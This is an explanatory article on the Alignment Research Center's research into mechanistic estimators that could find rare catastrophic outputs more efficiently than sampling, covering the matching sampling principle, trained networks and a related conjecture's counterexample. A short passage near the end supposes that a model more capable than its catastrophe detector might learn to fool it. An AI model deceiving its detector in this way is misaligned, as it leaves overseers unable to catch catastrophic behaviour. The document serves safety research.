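The motive is the risk that a capable AI system behaves well on every input its developers try but catastrophically on some rare input. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) starts from a simple training scheme in which developers build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs on which the model fails, and train the model to lower its probability of catastrophe. If catastrophes are rare, random inputs almost never cause one, so training has nothing to correct.

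Knowing the network's structure could help estimate the probability of rare outputs. Suppose an output is catastrophic when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to find one, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million inputs.

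The centre calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is deduced from the structure of the network, without assuming that a sample of inputs is representative. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator which, given the weights and an explanation about as long as the weights, is at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The explanation must work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise it could contain the answer. The principle is not fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no precise definition.

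*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for process in which developers watch training to detect structure as the model acquires it, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. The result for random networks applies only before training begins.

### Trained networks

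In a random network, the cumulants that the algorithm ignores are small, but training can make some of them large. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent activations that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $c = ab$ be a third. Each has mean zero, and no two are correlated, but the third cumulant $\mathbb{E}[abc]$ is 1. The sum $a+b+c$ equals 3 with probability 1/4. If instead $c = -ab$, the means and covariances are the same, but the sum never equals 3. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances must give the same estimate in both cases.

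Tracking every high-order cumulant would take far too much computation, so the estimator needs advice about which ones matter. The centre proposes updating this advice at each training step. One version would describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but the centre does not think this works as stated. For example, a network could first scramble its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled result.

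Wu and colleagues made a first attempt at training by estimation. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers, by gradient descent on an estimate of the average error. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are guaranteed only for random weights. The inputs were also Gaussian, whereas real models receive text or images, for which developers have examples but no formula for the distribution. Extending the method to such inputs is another open problem.

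Detecting catastrophes is a separate problem, because a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. A better estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would not help with that.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling, in the sense that its squared error summed over all sample budgets $N$ is finite. For sampling this sum is infinite, because the squared error is proportional to $1/N$. They found estimators with a finite sum for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim, and a proof checker confirmed it.

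The conjecture mattered because finiteness is a formal property that AI systems could search for, while "mechanistic" is not. Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle, not a refutation of it.
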